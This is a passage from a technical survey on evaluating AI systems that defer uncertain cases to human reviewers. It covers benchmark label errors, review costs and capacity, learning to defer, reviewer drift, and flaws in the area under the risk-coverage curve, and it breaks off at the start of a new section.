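Clinicians who reviewed the models' answers noticed that many of the "failures" looked reasonable. The developers then audited 150 cases. Two AI reviewers judged each patient without seeing the true condition or the benchmark's label, and the developers settled the 28 disagreements and checked the citations. The resulting reference labels were "escalate" for 110 patients, "routine care" for 32 and "undecided" for 8. The benchmark's original label differed from the new one in 37 of the 142 decided cases.

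In 25 of the 37, severity had been assigned to the condition rather than the patient. For example, a patient with anaemia who had black stools and took a blood thinner was probably bleeding internally, but was given the benign label for ordinary anaemia. In five more, DDXPlus's diagnosis software had suggested a danger that the symptoms didn't support. Three came from errors in converting the data to text, such as jaundice becoming a "yellow skin lesion". In two, nobody could have named the condition from the summary, and the last two were ambiguous.

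These errors affected the scores in both directions. The benchmark counted 156 answers as full misses, but only 89 of them were unsafe under the reference. It also passed or did not score 140 of the 325 answers that were unsafe under the reference.

The new rules use each patient's symptoms and history. Black stools, or coughing up blood at age 40 or over, now make a case serious, whatever the underlying condition. If the diagnosis software suggests a dangerous condition but the patient has none of its typical symptoms, that condition no longer counts. Every rule that changes a label needs a published source. When four AI reviewers read those sources, 12 of the 24 rules had to change. If the rules can't determine the right action, the case is excluded from scoring.

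The developers froze the rules and tested them on 250 new cases, using pass criteria written beforehand. The AI reviewers again judged the cases blind. The first round failed three of the six criteria, largely because of patients with a benign condition for whom the software had suggested a danger. The rules classed these patients as serious, but the reviewers escalated only 12 of 20. The developers set the whole group aside and drew another 250 cases. In the second round, the rules matched the reviewers' judgments on 196 of 203 decided cases (96.6 percent) and passed five criteria. One rule, about possible pregnancy with faintness or breathlessness, failed with 7 of 9, and the developers dropped it from the scoring.

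Much of the improvement comes from setting the troublesome cases aside. Without them, first-round agreement would already have been 96.0 percent instead of 92.3 percent.

The reviewers also weren't independent of the competition. They were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth, and Fable settled their disagreements in both rounds. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped draft the rules. A model may score better against a reference based on judgments similar to its own, so the order of the top models is only weakly supported until the clinicians now reviewing the ratings finish. The evidence that the old labels were faulty is stronger, because human clinicians noticed the problem first and most of the causes are easy to check.

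### The cases that were set aside

Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* explains that the benchmark excludes contentious cases because it prioritises consensus over breadth. The rules set aside 24 percent of the nearly 110,000 adult test patients in DDXPlus. These include patients with bronchitis and marked breathlessness, for whom the decision depends on an oxygen reading, and patients with anaemia who feel faint, for whom it depends on a blood count.

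Removing these cases made the labels more reliable, but it also made the test easier. In the audit, 27.0 percent of the models' answers to the set-aside cases counted as unsafe under the reference, compared with 14.8 percent for the remaining cases. If the set-aside cases made up 24 percent of patients, the overall unsafe rate would be about 17.7 percent. Cortico Health acknowledges that the benchmark understates failures on complex patients. Deferring matters most for these patients, so removing them weakens a test of withholding more than it would weaken a test of diagnosis.

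The reviewers could decide many of the set-aside cases. In the second round, the reference label was escalation for 38 of 46 and routine care for the other 8. But the developers could not find a rule with a published source that would reliably give the right label. For example, the reference label was escalation for 11 of 12 patients with initial HIV infection, but all such cases remain excluded.

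Adding "ask for more data" as a third action would make some of these cases usable. MedSafe-Dx allows only escalation or routine care, but asking for more data is the natural response to the breathless patient, whose oxygen level a doctor can measure during the same visit. Another option is to score each unsettled case under both possible labels. Routine care would receive a penalty of 7 or 0, and escalation for the right danger a penalty of 0 or 1. If one model still beats another when every unsettled case is given the label least favorable to the first model, the missing labels don't affect their ranking.

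Ye and colleagues recommend keeping unanswerable cases and changing their labels to "N/A". They had five copies of an AI agent recalculate each of the 1,047 answers in MedCalc-Bench's test set, and generally accepted a new label when at least four agreed. This gave 887 labels, of which 66 were "N/A" and another 220 differed from the original by more than 5 percent. These 286 cases suggest that at least 27 percent of the 1,047 original labels were wrong or impossible to calculate.

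Physicians then reviewed 50 of the most disputed cases. They agreed with 74 percent of the new labels and 20 percent of the old ones. But 160 cases got no new label because the agents couldn't agree on them, and Ye and colleagues describe these as the hard ones.

### Wrong labels penalize the careful model

MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, contains many faulty questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions per subject and estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57 percent of the sampled questions had errors. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In other cases two options are correct, no option is correct, or the question refers to missing material, such as "equation 16" of a text that isn't included.

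Suppose the answer key gives C for a question whose correct answer is B. A model that answers C earns a point, one that abstains earns nothing, and one that answers B may lose points. Ravikumar observes that no scoring scheme can avoid penalizing a model that rightly abstains on a faulty question, and therefore treats clean labels as a prerequisite for scoring abstention.

Wrong labels also limit how high a penalty a benchmark can use. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and each wrong answer loses λ points, a model that answers every question correctly scores

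$$(1-e)-\lambda e,$$

which is below zero once λ exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*. For an error rate of 6.49 percent, that happens at a penalty of about 14.4. If every faulty question counts against it, a perfect model would then score worse than one that answers nothing. Such a benchmark can't test whether a model is reliable enough for a task that demands 95 percent confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 19.

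Rates of rare errors are even more sensitive to mislabeling. In the factory, Model B clears 2 of 100 hazardous readings. Suppose the evaluator mislabels nine of the 900 safe readings, or 1 percent, as hazardous. Model B would clear about eight of those nine, so its measured unsafe-clearance rate would rise from 2 percent to about 9 percent, even though about eight of its ten apparent errors were correct decisions.

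Models can learn to reproduce wrong labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked all 400,000 scanned pages in a standard document classification benchmark and found that about 10.5 percent had the wrong label. The best model reported on this benchmark has an accuracy of 98.8 percent. If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, that model must have repeated the wrong label on nearly nine in ten of the mislabeled ones. About 35 percent of the test pages have an exact or near duplicate in the training set, which would make the wrong labels easier to reproduce. A model that abstained on the mislabeled pages would rank far lower.

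Corrected labels can change a ranking, but the published examples need careful reading. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first on MMLU's virology questions when they used only the sound ones. But the 16th-place ranking comes from a much longer list of models than the first-place ranking. Among the same ten models, Llama rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first, and with only 43 sound questions, a single answer separates first place from fifth.

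An evaluator can estimate the rate of label errors without rechecking every label. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), about 1,400 to 1,540 checks were typically enough to estimate the rate in a collection of 30,908 photographs to within two percentage points. The true rate was 8.09 percent. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) finds individual errors with a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Of the items it flagged, 81 percent were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. One leading model's answers matched the wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Land suspects that the leading model's training included the benchmark or fitted it too closely.

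### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree more about whether to withhold a decision than about which decision is right. Ashrafi and colleagues asked two oncologists to label 50 of their lung cancer cases independently. One matched the benchmark's label on all 50. The other matched 19 of the 20 "unsupported" labels but only 1 of the 10 "insufficient information" labels. These numbers are small, and the researchers had chosen 30 of the 50 cases because AI systems disagreed on them. Still, CliniCARE-Bench had a similar problem with its "indeterminate" verdicts.

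In seven of the oncologists' 16 disagreements, the record lacked information such as earlier treatment or how well the patient could manage daily life. One oncologist followed the benchmark's definition and called the information insufficient, while the other accepted the molecular evidence as enough. They disagreed about how much a doctor needs to know before deciding, and more votes wouldn't settle that. The evaluator has to choose a rule, state it and accept that some competent doctors would apply another. Ashrafi and colleagues published both sets of labels rather than forcing a consensus.

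In other disagreements, the experts are answering the same question but the evidence is unclear. Evaluators usually take a majority vote, but *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that a 2–1 vote means something very different from a 3–0 vote. Giving both the same label biases the test against models that express uncertainty. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than random guessing. If experts split evenly on every case and the label comes from one of them chosen at random, even the best expert will match it only half the time.

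The votes can stay in the label as probabilities. Suppose three engineers examine a reading and one calls it hazardous. With the factory's prices, the actions cost:

| Action | Majority label ("safe") | One-third chance of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Clear | 0.00 | 6.67 |
| Defer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the majority label, clearing the machine is the best action. With the votes, it is by far the worst, and deferring is best.

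Three votes give a rough estimate, and engineers with the same training may make the same mistakes. If someone later opens the machine, what they find should replace the votes. Until then, the evaluator can report results separately for unanimous and divided cases, and publish every vote, because readers can't tell from a majority label whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

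## Counting the people who receive deferred cases

The factory's cost table assigns a fixed 0.5 units to each deferral. That figure is right only if the engineer never makes a mistake and always has time for another reading. Both assumptions favor Model B, because Model A never defers.

### When the engineers make mistakes

Suppose the engineers miss 10 percent of the hazards they review and raise false alarms on 5 percent of the safe readings. Out of every 1,000 readings, Model B sends them 20 hazardous ones and 70 safe ones. On average, they miss 2 hazards, which adds 40 units to Model B's total, and stop 3.5 safe machines, which adds another 3.5. The total rises from 95 to 138.5 units, or 0.139 per reading.

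That is still well below Model A's 0.240, but shutting down all 90 machines without a review now gives a lower total, 0.120 per reading. The shutdowns add 70 units, while the engineers' time and mistakes add 88.5. At this false-alarm rate, reviewing all 90 is worthwhile only if the engineers miss fewer than about 5.4 percent of the hazards.

Reviews can still help, but Model B should defer fewer readings. For a reading with hazard probability *p*, the expected cost of deferring is now

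$$0.5+0.1\times 20p+0.05\times(1-p)=0.55+1.95p.$$

Clearing has an expected loss of 20*p* and alerting has one of 1 − *p*, so deferring has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.030 and 0.153. With a perfect engineer, the range was 0.025 to 0.5. The engineer's mistakes barely change the lower limit but reduce the upper one by more than two thirds, because they add the most loss on readings that are probably hazardous. More than a fifth of the readings that Model B defers are hazardous, so some of them must lie above the new upper limit and should trigger an alert immediately.

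Under the null policy of deferring everything, the loss also rises, from 0.500 to 0.745 per reading, because the engineers would miss 10 of the 100 hazards and stop 45 safe machines.

### When there are more deferrals than time

If each check takes six minutes, 90 checks take nine hours. An engineer with four free hours can do 40 of them, and the other 50 readings get whatever default the factory has chosen. If the 40 are a random selection, about 11 hazardous machines are among the 50 that nobody checks. Model B's cost then depends mostly on the default:

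| Reviewers | Readings nobody checks | Cost per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, unlimited time | None | 0.095 |
| Fallible, unlimited time | None | 0.139 |
| Fallible, time for 40 of 90 | 50, cleared | 0.312 |
| Fallible, time for 40 of 90 | 50, alerted | 0.128 |
| None | 90, alerted | 0.120 |

Model B has a higher loss than Model A if deferred cases beyond the reviewers' capacity are cleared, but about half Model A's loss if those cases trigger alerts. A leaderboard that assigned a flat loss of 0.5 to each deferral would show 0.095 in every row that has reviewers.

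The engineer can do better than pick readings at random, and the best order also depends on the default. If unchecked machines keep running, a review saves 18.05*p* − 0.55 units, so the engineer should start with the readings most likely to be hazardous. If unchecked machines shut down, a review saves 0.45 − 2.95*p* units, so the engineer should start with the readings least likely to be hazardous.

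### The PhysioNet heart-murmur challenge

The George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge is a yearly contest in analyzing medical signals. In 2022, its organizers made the price of expert time depend on how many patients a system referred, rather than using a flat fee. *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* (Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results.

The data came from two screening campaigns in northeastern Brazil that used an electronic stethoscope to record the heartbeats of 1,452 patients, most of them children. A murmur is an extra sound that turbulent blood flow makes in the heart. One specialist listened to the recordings, looked at their waveforms and marked each patient's murmur as "present", "absent" or, if the specialist couldn't tell, "unknown". Other experts, who also had the results of ultrasound scans and further examinations, judged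 whether each patient's heart function was normal or abnormal. Competitors had to predict both labels from the sound and basic facts such as age and height. The organizers kept 30 percent of the data hidden for the final test.

They ranked the murmur predictions by a weighted accuracy:

$$\frac{5\,m_{PP}+3\,m_{UU}+m_{AA}}{5\,m_{P}+3\,m_{U}+m_{A}}.$$

Here *m*<sub>P</sub>, *m*<sub>U</sub> and *m*<sub>A</sub> are the numbers of patients whom the specialist marked "present", "unknown" and "absent", and the doubled letters count those whom the program marked the same way. An answer of "unknown" earns credit only when the specialist was also unsure, so it predicts the specialist's doubt and can't express the program's own uncertainty. A program that assigns equal probability to "present" and "absent" on a clear recording should answer "present", because "unknown" would earn nothing.

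The weights also keep a program from winning just by withholding answers. On the test set, a program that answered "unknown" for everyone would score about 0.11, and one that answered "present" for everyone would score about 0.53. Two of the 40 ranked entries had exactly the same accuracy and weighted accuracy as the always-"present" program, and five scored lower.

For heart function, the organizers ranked entries by cost. Each patient costs 10 dollars to screen by computer, a treatment costs 10,000, and a missed or late treatment costs 50,000. If a program refers a share *x* of the patients to an expert, the expert's time costs, per patient in the whole cohort,

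$$g(x)=25+397x-1718x^2+11296x^4.$$

The organizers chose this curve so that the cost per referral is lowest when a quarter of the patients are referred. Fewer referrals leave experts idle, and more overload them. Since treating an abnormal heart in time saves 40,000 dollars, the curve also determines how likely an abnormality must be before one more referral pays for itself:

| Share referred | Expert cost per patient in the cohort | Expert cost per referral | One more referral pays if the chance of abnormality is above |
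|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $61 | $244 | 0.6% |
| 50% | $500 | $1,000 | 10.8% |
| 75% | $2,931 | $3,907 | 42.2% |
| 100% | $10,000 | $10,000 | (never pays) |

If every deferral carried the same penalty, the last column would be the same in every row. Here, a patient with a 20 percent chance of heart trouble is worth referring when the experts are seeing half of the cohort, but not when they are seeing three quarters of it.

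The contest's official page, also titled *Heart Murmur Detection from Phonocardiogram Recordings* (Reyna, Kiarashinejad and colleagues, 2022), defines the same cost for murmur programs. It counts both "present" and "unknown" as referrals, so the two answers have the same cost. The organizers did not use this version for the ranking, and they already knew its weakness. When the contest opened, Hudak (2022) pointed out in the forum thread *2022 - Proposed metric* that the draft metric made the two answers interchangeable and so reduced the task to two classes. The organizers agreed and changed the draft the same day to send "unknown" patients directly to a specialist at a higher cost. A month later, another competitor observed that answering "present" for everyone still scored quite well.

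The two final rankings had some teams in common near the top, but also large differences:

| Team | Rank on weighted accuracy (murmurs) | Rank on cost (heart function) |
|---|---|---|
| HearHeart | 1 | 10 |
| CUED_Acoustics | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| CAU_UMN | 5 | 5 |
| prna | 20 | 2 |
| Melbourne_Kangas | 28 | 3 |

Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues report in their conference paper, *Heart Murmur Detection from Phonocardiogram Recordings*, that the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.59, where 1 would mean the same order. The differences can't be credited to the metrics alone, because each metric ranked programs on a different task. Heart function was also much harder to classify from the recordings. The ranked programs averaged 72 percent accuracy on murmurs and 54 percent on heart function, although the murmur task had more classes.

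Comparing programs on a single task is fairer, because they give the same kind of answer about the same patients. On the heart function task, ranking by cost instead of accuracy did change the winner. The team Leicester Fox had the highest accuracy, 62.1 percent, but came 26th on cost, at 13,844 dollars per patient. CUED_Acoustics won with a cost of 11,144 dollars per patient and an accuracy of 60.2 percent.

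Referring every patient costs about 15,083 dollars. Two of the 39 ranked entries cost exactly that much, and six cost more. Referring a random 79 percent of patients would cost about 13,000 dollars on average, and 19 entries cost more than that. A perfect program would cost about 5,600 dollars. The winner therefore achieved only about a quarter of the possible saving over random referral, which fits the organizers' view that heart sounds alone give little information about heart function.

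The formula models experts' time more realistically than their judgment. It assumes that every referred patient gets the right diagnosis, so it leaves out the expert errors that raised Model B's cost to 0.139. Reyna and colleagues also caution that healthcare costs can be a poor proxy for health needs, and that a health system should fit the cost function to its own patients and resources.

### Training a model on where people do better

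The contest gave its competitors the true labels but no record of how ordinary doctors would have judged the same recordings. A program trained on these data can learn where its own predictions are uncertain, but not where a doctor would do better. Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, which adds the human's answers to the training data.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version, which comes from Mozannar and Sontag. The model has one output for each class and an extra one for "defer". For a case with true class *y* and human answer *m*, training minimizes

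$$-\log q_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}},$$

where the *q* are the model's outputs, scaled to add up to 1. The first term rewards the model for finding the true class. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases that the human got right. With enough data, the trained model defers when the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's own chance with its best class.

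This rule treats all mistakes as equal and human time as free, so it would suit the factory badly. The engineers are right with probability 0.95 − 0.05*p*, which is higher than the model's probability when *p* is between about 0.053 and 0.905, so the rule defers in that range. With the factory's prices, the best range for deferring was 0.030 to 0.153. A model that followed the standard rule would clear some machines that should be reviewed and send the engineers many that it should stop.

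*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses both omissions. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud, a second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly, and an optimizer assigns a whole batch of cases within each analyst's limit for that batch. The limit applies to each batch because an analyst who can review 600 cases a month can't review all 600 on one day. Training the second model requires only one analyst's answer per case, whereas earlier methods for teams required every analyst to label every case.

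They also warn against the common shortcut of training the classifier and the deferral rule together without penalizing the classifier for mistakes on cases it defers. The classifier then does especially badly on those cases, which matters only when an analyst is out sick and the classifier has to decide them. An evaluator should therefore test such a system with fewer reviewers than it was trained to expect.

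### Simulated and real experts

Few public datasets include several people's answers to each case, so researchers often invent the people. Alves and colleagues describe a typical invented expert, who labels photographs perfectly in some of ten categories and guesses at random in the others. They argue that this is too simple, since real people's mistakes depend on how hard the case is. Their own test used nine synthetic fraud analysts whose errors depended on the details of each case, and their system cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4 percent on average. These analysts are more realistic than ones who err at random, but they are still invented, so the result can't show how much a real fraud team would save.

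The weakness matters because cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. Konuk, Welch and colleagues checked this with doctors in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. Their dataset covers 3,652 patients with ovarian tumors from 20 centers in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors assessed the ultrasound examinations, about 14 for each patient, and laboratory analysis of the tissue provided the true diagnosis. As the model became less certain, the doctors' error rate rose, though more slowly than the model's error rate.

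For the factory, this means that an error rate from routine checks would understate how often the engineers err on deferred readings. If they miss 10 percent of hazards in general but 20 percent of those that Model B defers, Model B's cost is 0.179 per reading, not the 0.139 that the 10 percent rate would give.

Konuk and colleagues scored every final decision, whether a doctor or the model made it. Deferring the uncertain cases to doctors gave better results than either the doctors or the model alone. On images from ultrasound machines missing from the training data, the combination raised F1 by about 4 percent over either alone and took 75 percent less of the doctors' time than having them read everything. Past a certain point, more referrals made the results worse, because the doctors were getting cases that the model handled better. These figures describe each system at its best setting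 on the test data, so a hospital that must choose its setting beforehand should expect somewhat smaller gains.

### Estimating what deferral changed

The owner of a running system may want to know whether deferring cases to people has helped. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends mostly on cases the model handled itself. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, approach the question like the evaluation of a drug. Deferral is the treatment, and each deferred case has two possible outcomes, one with the person's answer and one with the model's.

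If the evaluator can still run the model on the deferred cases, both outcomes are visible. The effect is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{effect on deferred cases}=\text{human accuracy}-\text{model accuracy}.$$

If Model B had cleared all 90 deferred readings, it would have been right on 70 of them, or 77.8 percent. The engineers are right on 84.5 on average, or 93.9 percent, so the effect of deferring on these readings is about 16 percentage points. Accuracy over all 1,000 readings rises by only 1.45 points, which is that effect multiplied by the 9 percent of readings deferred. A manager who wants to know how much the engineers improve accuracy on the cases they see needs the larger number. The method also works with utilities in place of accuracy.

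When the model's answers to the deferred cases are missing, for example because a vendor won't release them to an auditor, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity, a method economists use to study rules with a sharp cut-off. Model B sends a reading with a hazard probability of 0.49 to an engineer and raises an automatic alert at 0.51. The two readings are otherwise much alike, so a jump in accuracy at the cut-off estimates what the engineer adds there. Choe and colleagues' method for abstaining classifiers requires a system that sometimes withholds answers at random, which Model B doesn't do.

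The estimate holds only near the cut-off, so it does not apply to a reading at 0.1. It also assumes that the accuracy of both the engineer and the model would change smoothly across the cut-off, which data can contradict but never confirm. The estimate is most useful for tuning how often the system defers. The system is deferring too much if people are less accurate than the model at the cut-off, and too little if they are more accurate.

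Palomba and colleagues tried both methods on seven deferral systems and five datasets, one of them synthetic. On tweets that people had labeled for hate speech, deferring everything raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Deferring only a tenth of the tweets raised accuracy on that tenth by 29.5 points, or about 3 points overall, with people labeling a tenth as many tweets. The exception was galaxy classification, where people did worse on the deferred images than the model would have when the system deferred more than 30 percent. When it deferred 10 and 20 percent, the estimated gains were 9.6 and 6.8 points, but neither was statistically significant after correcting for the study's 665 tests.

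On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26.2 points. The gains for female patients were smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that deferral helped men and not women, which is slightly too strong, because an uncertain gain isn't evidence of no gain. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be more convincing. Still, overall accuracy alone would not have revealed a possible difference.

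Without the model's predictions on deferred cases, most estimates on the real datasets were too uncertain to use, because few test cases lay near any one cut-off. Evaluators should therefore insist on having these predictions whenever they can get them.

### Reviewers who change with their workload

Palomba and colleagues assume that the result on one case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers. Any benchmark that looks up a recorded human answer for each deferred case relies on the same assumption. Three studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt this assumption.

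In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's bias can spread to its reviewers. They first looked at the mix of cases that three deferral methods pass on. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred 38 to 48 percent of the collapsed lungs. With galaxy images, the researchers made one class rare by removing training examples of it. That class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90 percent with two of the methods, and from 46 to 67 percent with the third.

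A safety system should often send rare and dangerous cases to a person, but the resulting mix of cases may affect how well that person judges them. Pesenti and colleagues asked volunteers to sort 150 galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth", without telling them the proportions or whether their answers were right. One group got an even mix, while each of the other two got a mix in which 90 percent of the galaxies belonged to one class. After exclusions, 226 people remained. The group with the even mix was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 65 and 66 percent for the other two.

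Volunteers did worse on whichever class was common. They recognized 72 percent of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, but 62 percent when nearly all the galaxies were smooth and 79 percent when few were. In studies of airport screeners and mammogram readers, by contrast, people overlooked targets because they were rare. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that the volunteers expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, volunteers in the skewed groups were more often wrong when they switched. That analysis was exploratory, and the volunteers were not experts.

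The skew moved mistakes from one class to the other more than it increased their total. Volunteers who saw mostly smooth galaxies got 86 percent of the other galaxies right, so their average over the two classes was 74 percent, close to the balanced group's 75 percent. The direction of such a shift matters for the factory because a false alarm loses 1 unit and a missed hazard loses 20. Most of the readings that Model B defers are safe, so engineers who behaved like the volunteers would raise more false alarms, while engineers who behaved like the airport screeners would miss more hazards. An evaluator can't tell which to expect without testing real engineers on the mix of safe and hazardous readings that each model sends them. Telling the engineers the mix beforehand might also help, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest.

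Queues make cases depend on each other in a different way, because each deferral delays the ones behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question or adds it to an expert's queue. In the main experiment, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The queue holds eight questions, and the expert finishes a question in 35 percent of rounds.

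With these penalties, the wait alone changes the decision a great deal. If the queue is empty, a new question waits 1.9 rounds on average and the penalty for deferring it is about 0.31, so the model should keep any answer with a better than 69 percent chance of being right. If seven questions are already waiting, the wait rises to about 22 rounds and the penalty to 0.91, so the model should keep any answer with a better than 9 percent chance. The best policy defers even less often, because it also counts the delay each deferral adds for later questions. A benchmark with one fixed cut-off would mark many of these decisions as errors.

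The system also has to estimate the model's reliability during use, and it gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the question. If a few early reviews wrongly make the model look reliable, the system stops deferring that kind of question and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews.

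The study tested the method on mathematical and medical questions, using small language models that answered each question 20 times and measuring confidence by how often the answers agreed. On the mathematical questions, agreement was a fair guide to accuracy, and a rule that treated it as the probability of being correct did about as well as the basic learning method over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, they were correct only 79 percent of the time for one model and 68 percent for another. The same rule's avoidable losses there were 20 to 65 times those of the best learning method. When the expert could keep up with every deferral, taking the queue into account made no difference. Like the PhysioNet formula, the study assumes that experts are always right, so it measures the effects of congestion but not of fatigue.

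Mou and colleagues studied reviewers whose skill drifts over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Averaging over such changes can lead to the wrong decision. If engineers miss 5 percent of hazards in the morning and 15 percent in the afternoon, their average is 10 percent. Reviewing Model B's deferrals costs 68.5 units per 1,000 readings in the morning and 108.5 in the afternoon, while shutting the machines down costs 70. The factory should therefore review in the morning and shut down in the afternoon, but using the average would lead it to shut down all day.

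Mou and colleagues built two deferral methods that allow for drift. One learns a separate deferral rule for each point in a working session, and the other also tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. They compared both with ordinary learning to defer on a set of everyday photographs, using simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the combined accuracy of person and model was 90.4 percent with ordinary learning to defer, and 93.8 and 93.7 percent with the new methods. For the other two annotators, the gains were about 2 points and 1 point.

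They then replaced the simulated answers with each annotator's 200 actual answers, in the original order. The tracking method's gains were almost the same, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. More studies with simulated experts should include this check. Most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback on recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so a factory might get most of the gain from a timetable based on those usual changes.

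The evidence from medicine is weaker. On chest X-rays, the average area under the curve rose from 0.792 to 0.837, but the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart. The gain in a real radiology department would probably be smaller.

### What a benchmark needs to record

To score deferral properly, a benchmark needs recorded human decisions. These should cover every test case, because models defer different cases and a deferred case can't be scored without a human answer. Konuk and colleagues had decisions from 14 doctors per patient, which is exceptional, but even two or three reviewers per case would let an evaluator draw one at random for each deferral and see how much the result depends on which reviewers are drawn.

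Logs from a system already in use can't replace such a collection, because they contain human answers, and often the truth, only for the cases that the old system deferred. A factory can fill this gap by sending its engineers a small random sample of the readings that the model decided by itself. The engineers shouldn't know which readings these are, or they may treat them as routine. The log should also record whether reviewers saw the model's prediction, since Pesenti and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers moved toward the prediction when it was shown.

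The review fee and the limit on reviews both depend on how long each decision takes. PRAIM recorded reading times, but many datasets with human labels contain only the answers. If a reading takes six minutes, a manager can check the fee by multiplying that time by an engineer's wage. At the same rate, 90 reviews would take nine hours, which is too long for one shift.

For each decision, the benchmark also needs to record when the reviewer made it, how many cases came before it in the session, and the number and mix of cases waiting. If it also records arrival times, an evaluator can replay a working day, place each model's deferrals in a queue, and apply the default to any case that passes its deadline. Mou and colleagues point out that a running record of someone's mistakes could also be used to monitor that person at work, and recommend using it only for deferral decisions. A public benchmark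 can replace names with codes and still keep the order of the cases.

Where such records don't exist, the evaluator can vary the reviewers' error rates and capacity as well as the prices. If the engineers have time for all 90 readings and raise false alarms on 5 percent of the safe ones, Model B stays cheaper than Model A as long as their miss rate is no more than about 35 percent. If they have time for only 40 and the rest are cleared, Model B is more expensive than Model A even if the engineers never make a mistake.

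## Comparing models over every level of caution

Calculating expected cost requires knowing the costs involved, or at least a plausible range for them. A researcher who publishes a new method may have no particular factory in mind, and a buyer may have to choose a model before anyone has settled what a mistake costs. In either case, an evaluator can compare the models at every possible cut-off.

### Drawing the curve by hand

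A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with the action rate, or coverage. To draw one, the evaluator has the model name a class for every case and sorts the predictions from most to least confident. The error rate among the top one, the top two, and so on gives the points of the curve. Here are two new models, C and D, on ten readings each:

| Readings decided | C's next prediction | C's selective risk | D's next prediction | D's selective risk |
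|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 100.0% | Right | 0.0% |
| 2 | Right | 50.0% | Right | 0.0% |
| 3 | Right | 33.3% | Right | 0.0% |
| 4 | Right | 25.0% | Wrong | 25.0% |
| 5 | Right | 20.0% | Wrong | 40.0% |
| 6 | Right | 16.7% | Wrong | 50.0% |
| 7 | Right | 14.3% | Right | 42.9% |
| 8 | Right | 12.5% | Right | 37.5% |
| 9 | Right | 11.1% | Right | 33.3% |
| 10 | Wrong | 20.0% | Right | 30.0% |

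The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. Averaging the two columns gives 0.303 for Model C and 0.259 for Model D, so Model D does better on this measure.

This result is strange because Model C is right on 80 percent of the readings and Model D on only 70 percent. Model C's confidence is also a better guide to its mistakes, as measured by the failure AUROC. This is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction by the same model in which the right one has the higher confidence. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores. Model C ranks 8 of its 16 pairs correctly (0.50), and Model D ranks 9 of 21 (0.43).

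### Why AURC punishes confident mistakes so heavily

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) identified this flaw and illustrated it with a similar example of 20 predictions. The flaw arises because the denominator changes from row to row. Model C's first mistake counts as 1/1 in the first row, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, and so contributes 0.293 of the model's AURC of 0.303. If that mistake had come second, Model C's AURC would have been 0.203 and it would have ranked first.

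The effect also occurs in large samples. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is an error rate in which each mistake is weighted by −ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of predictions with lower confidence. A mistake in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. The weight increases without limit as *q* approaches 1.

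Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where one method had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC than another but a worse AURC. That method made 446 mistakes, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its curve, up to a coverage of about 27 percent. Both methods made their most confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabeled photographs, so using AURC may make label errors even more harmful to a comparison.

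### Averaging the generalized risk instead

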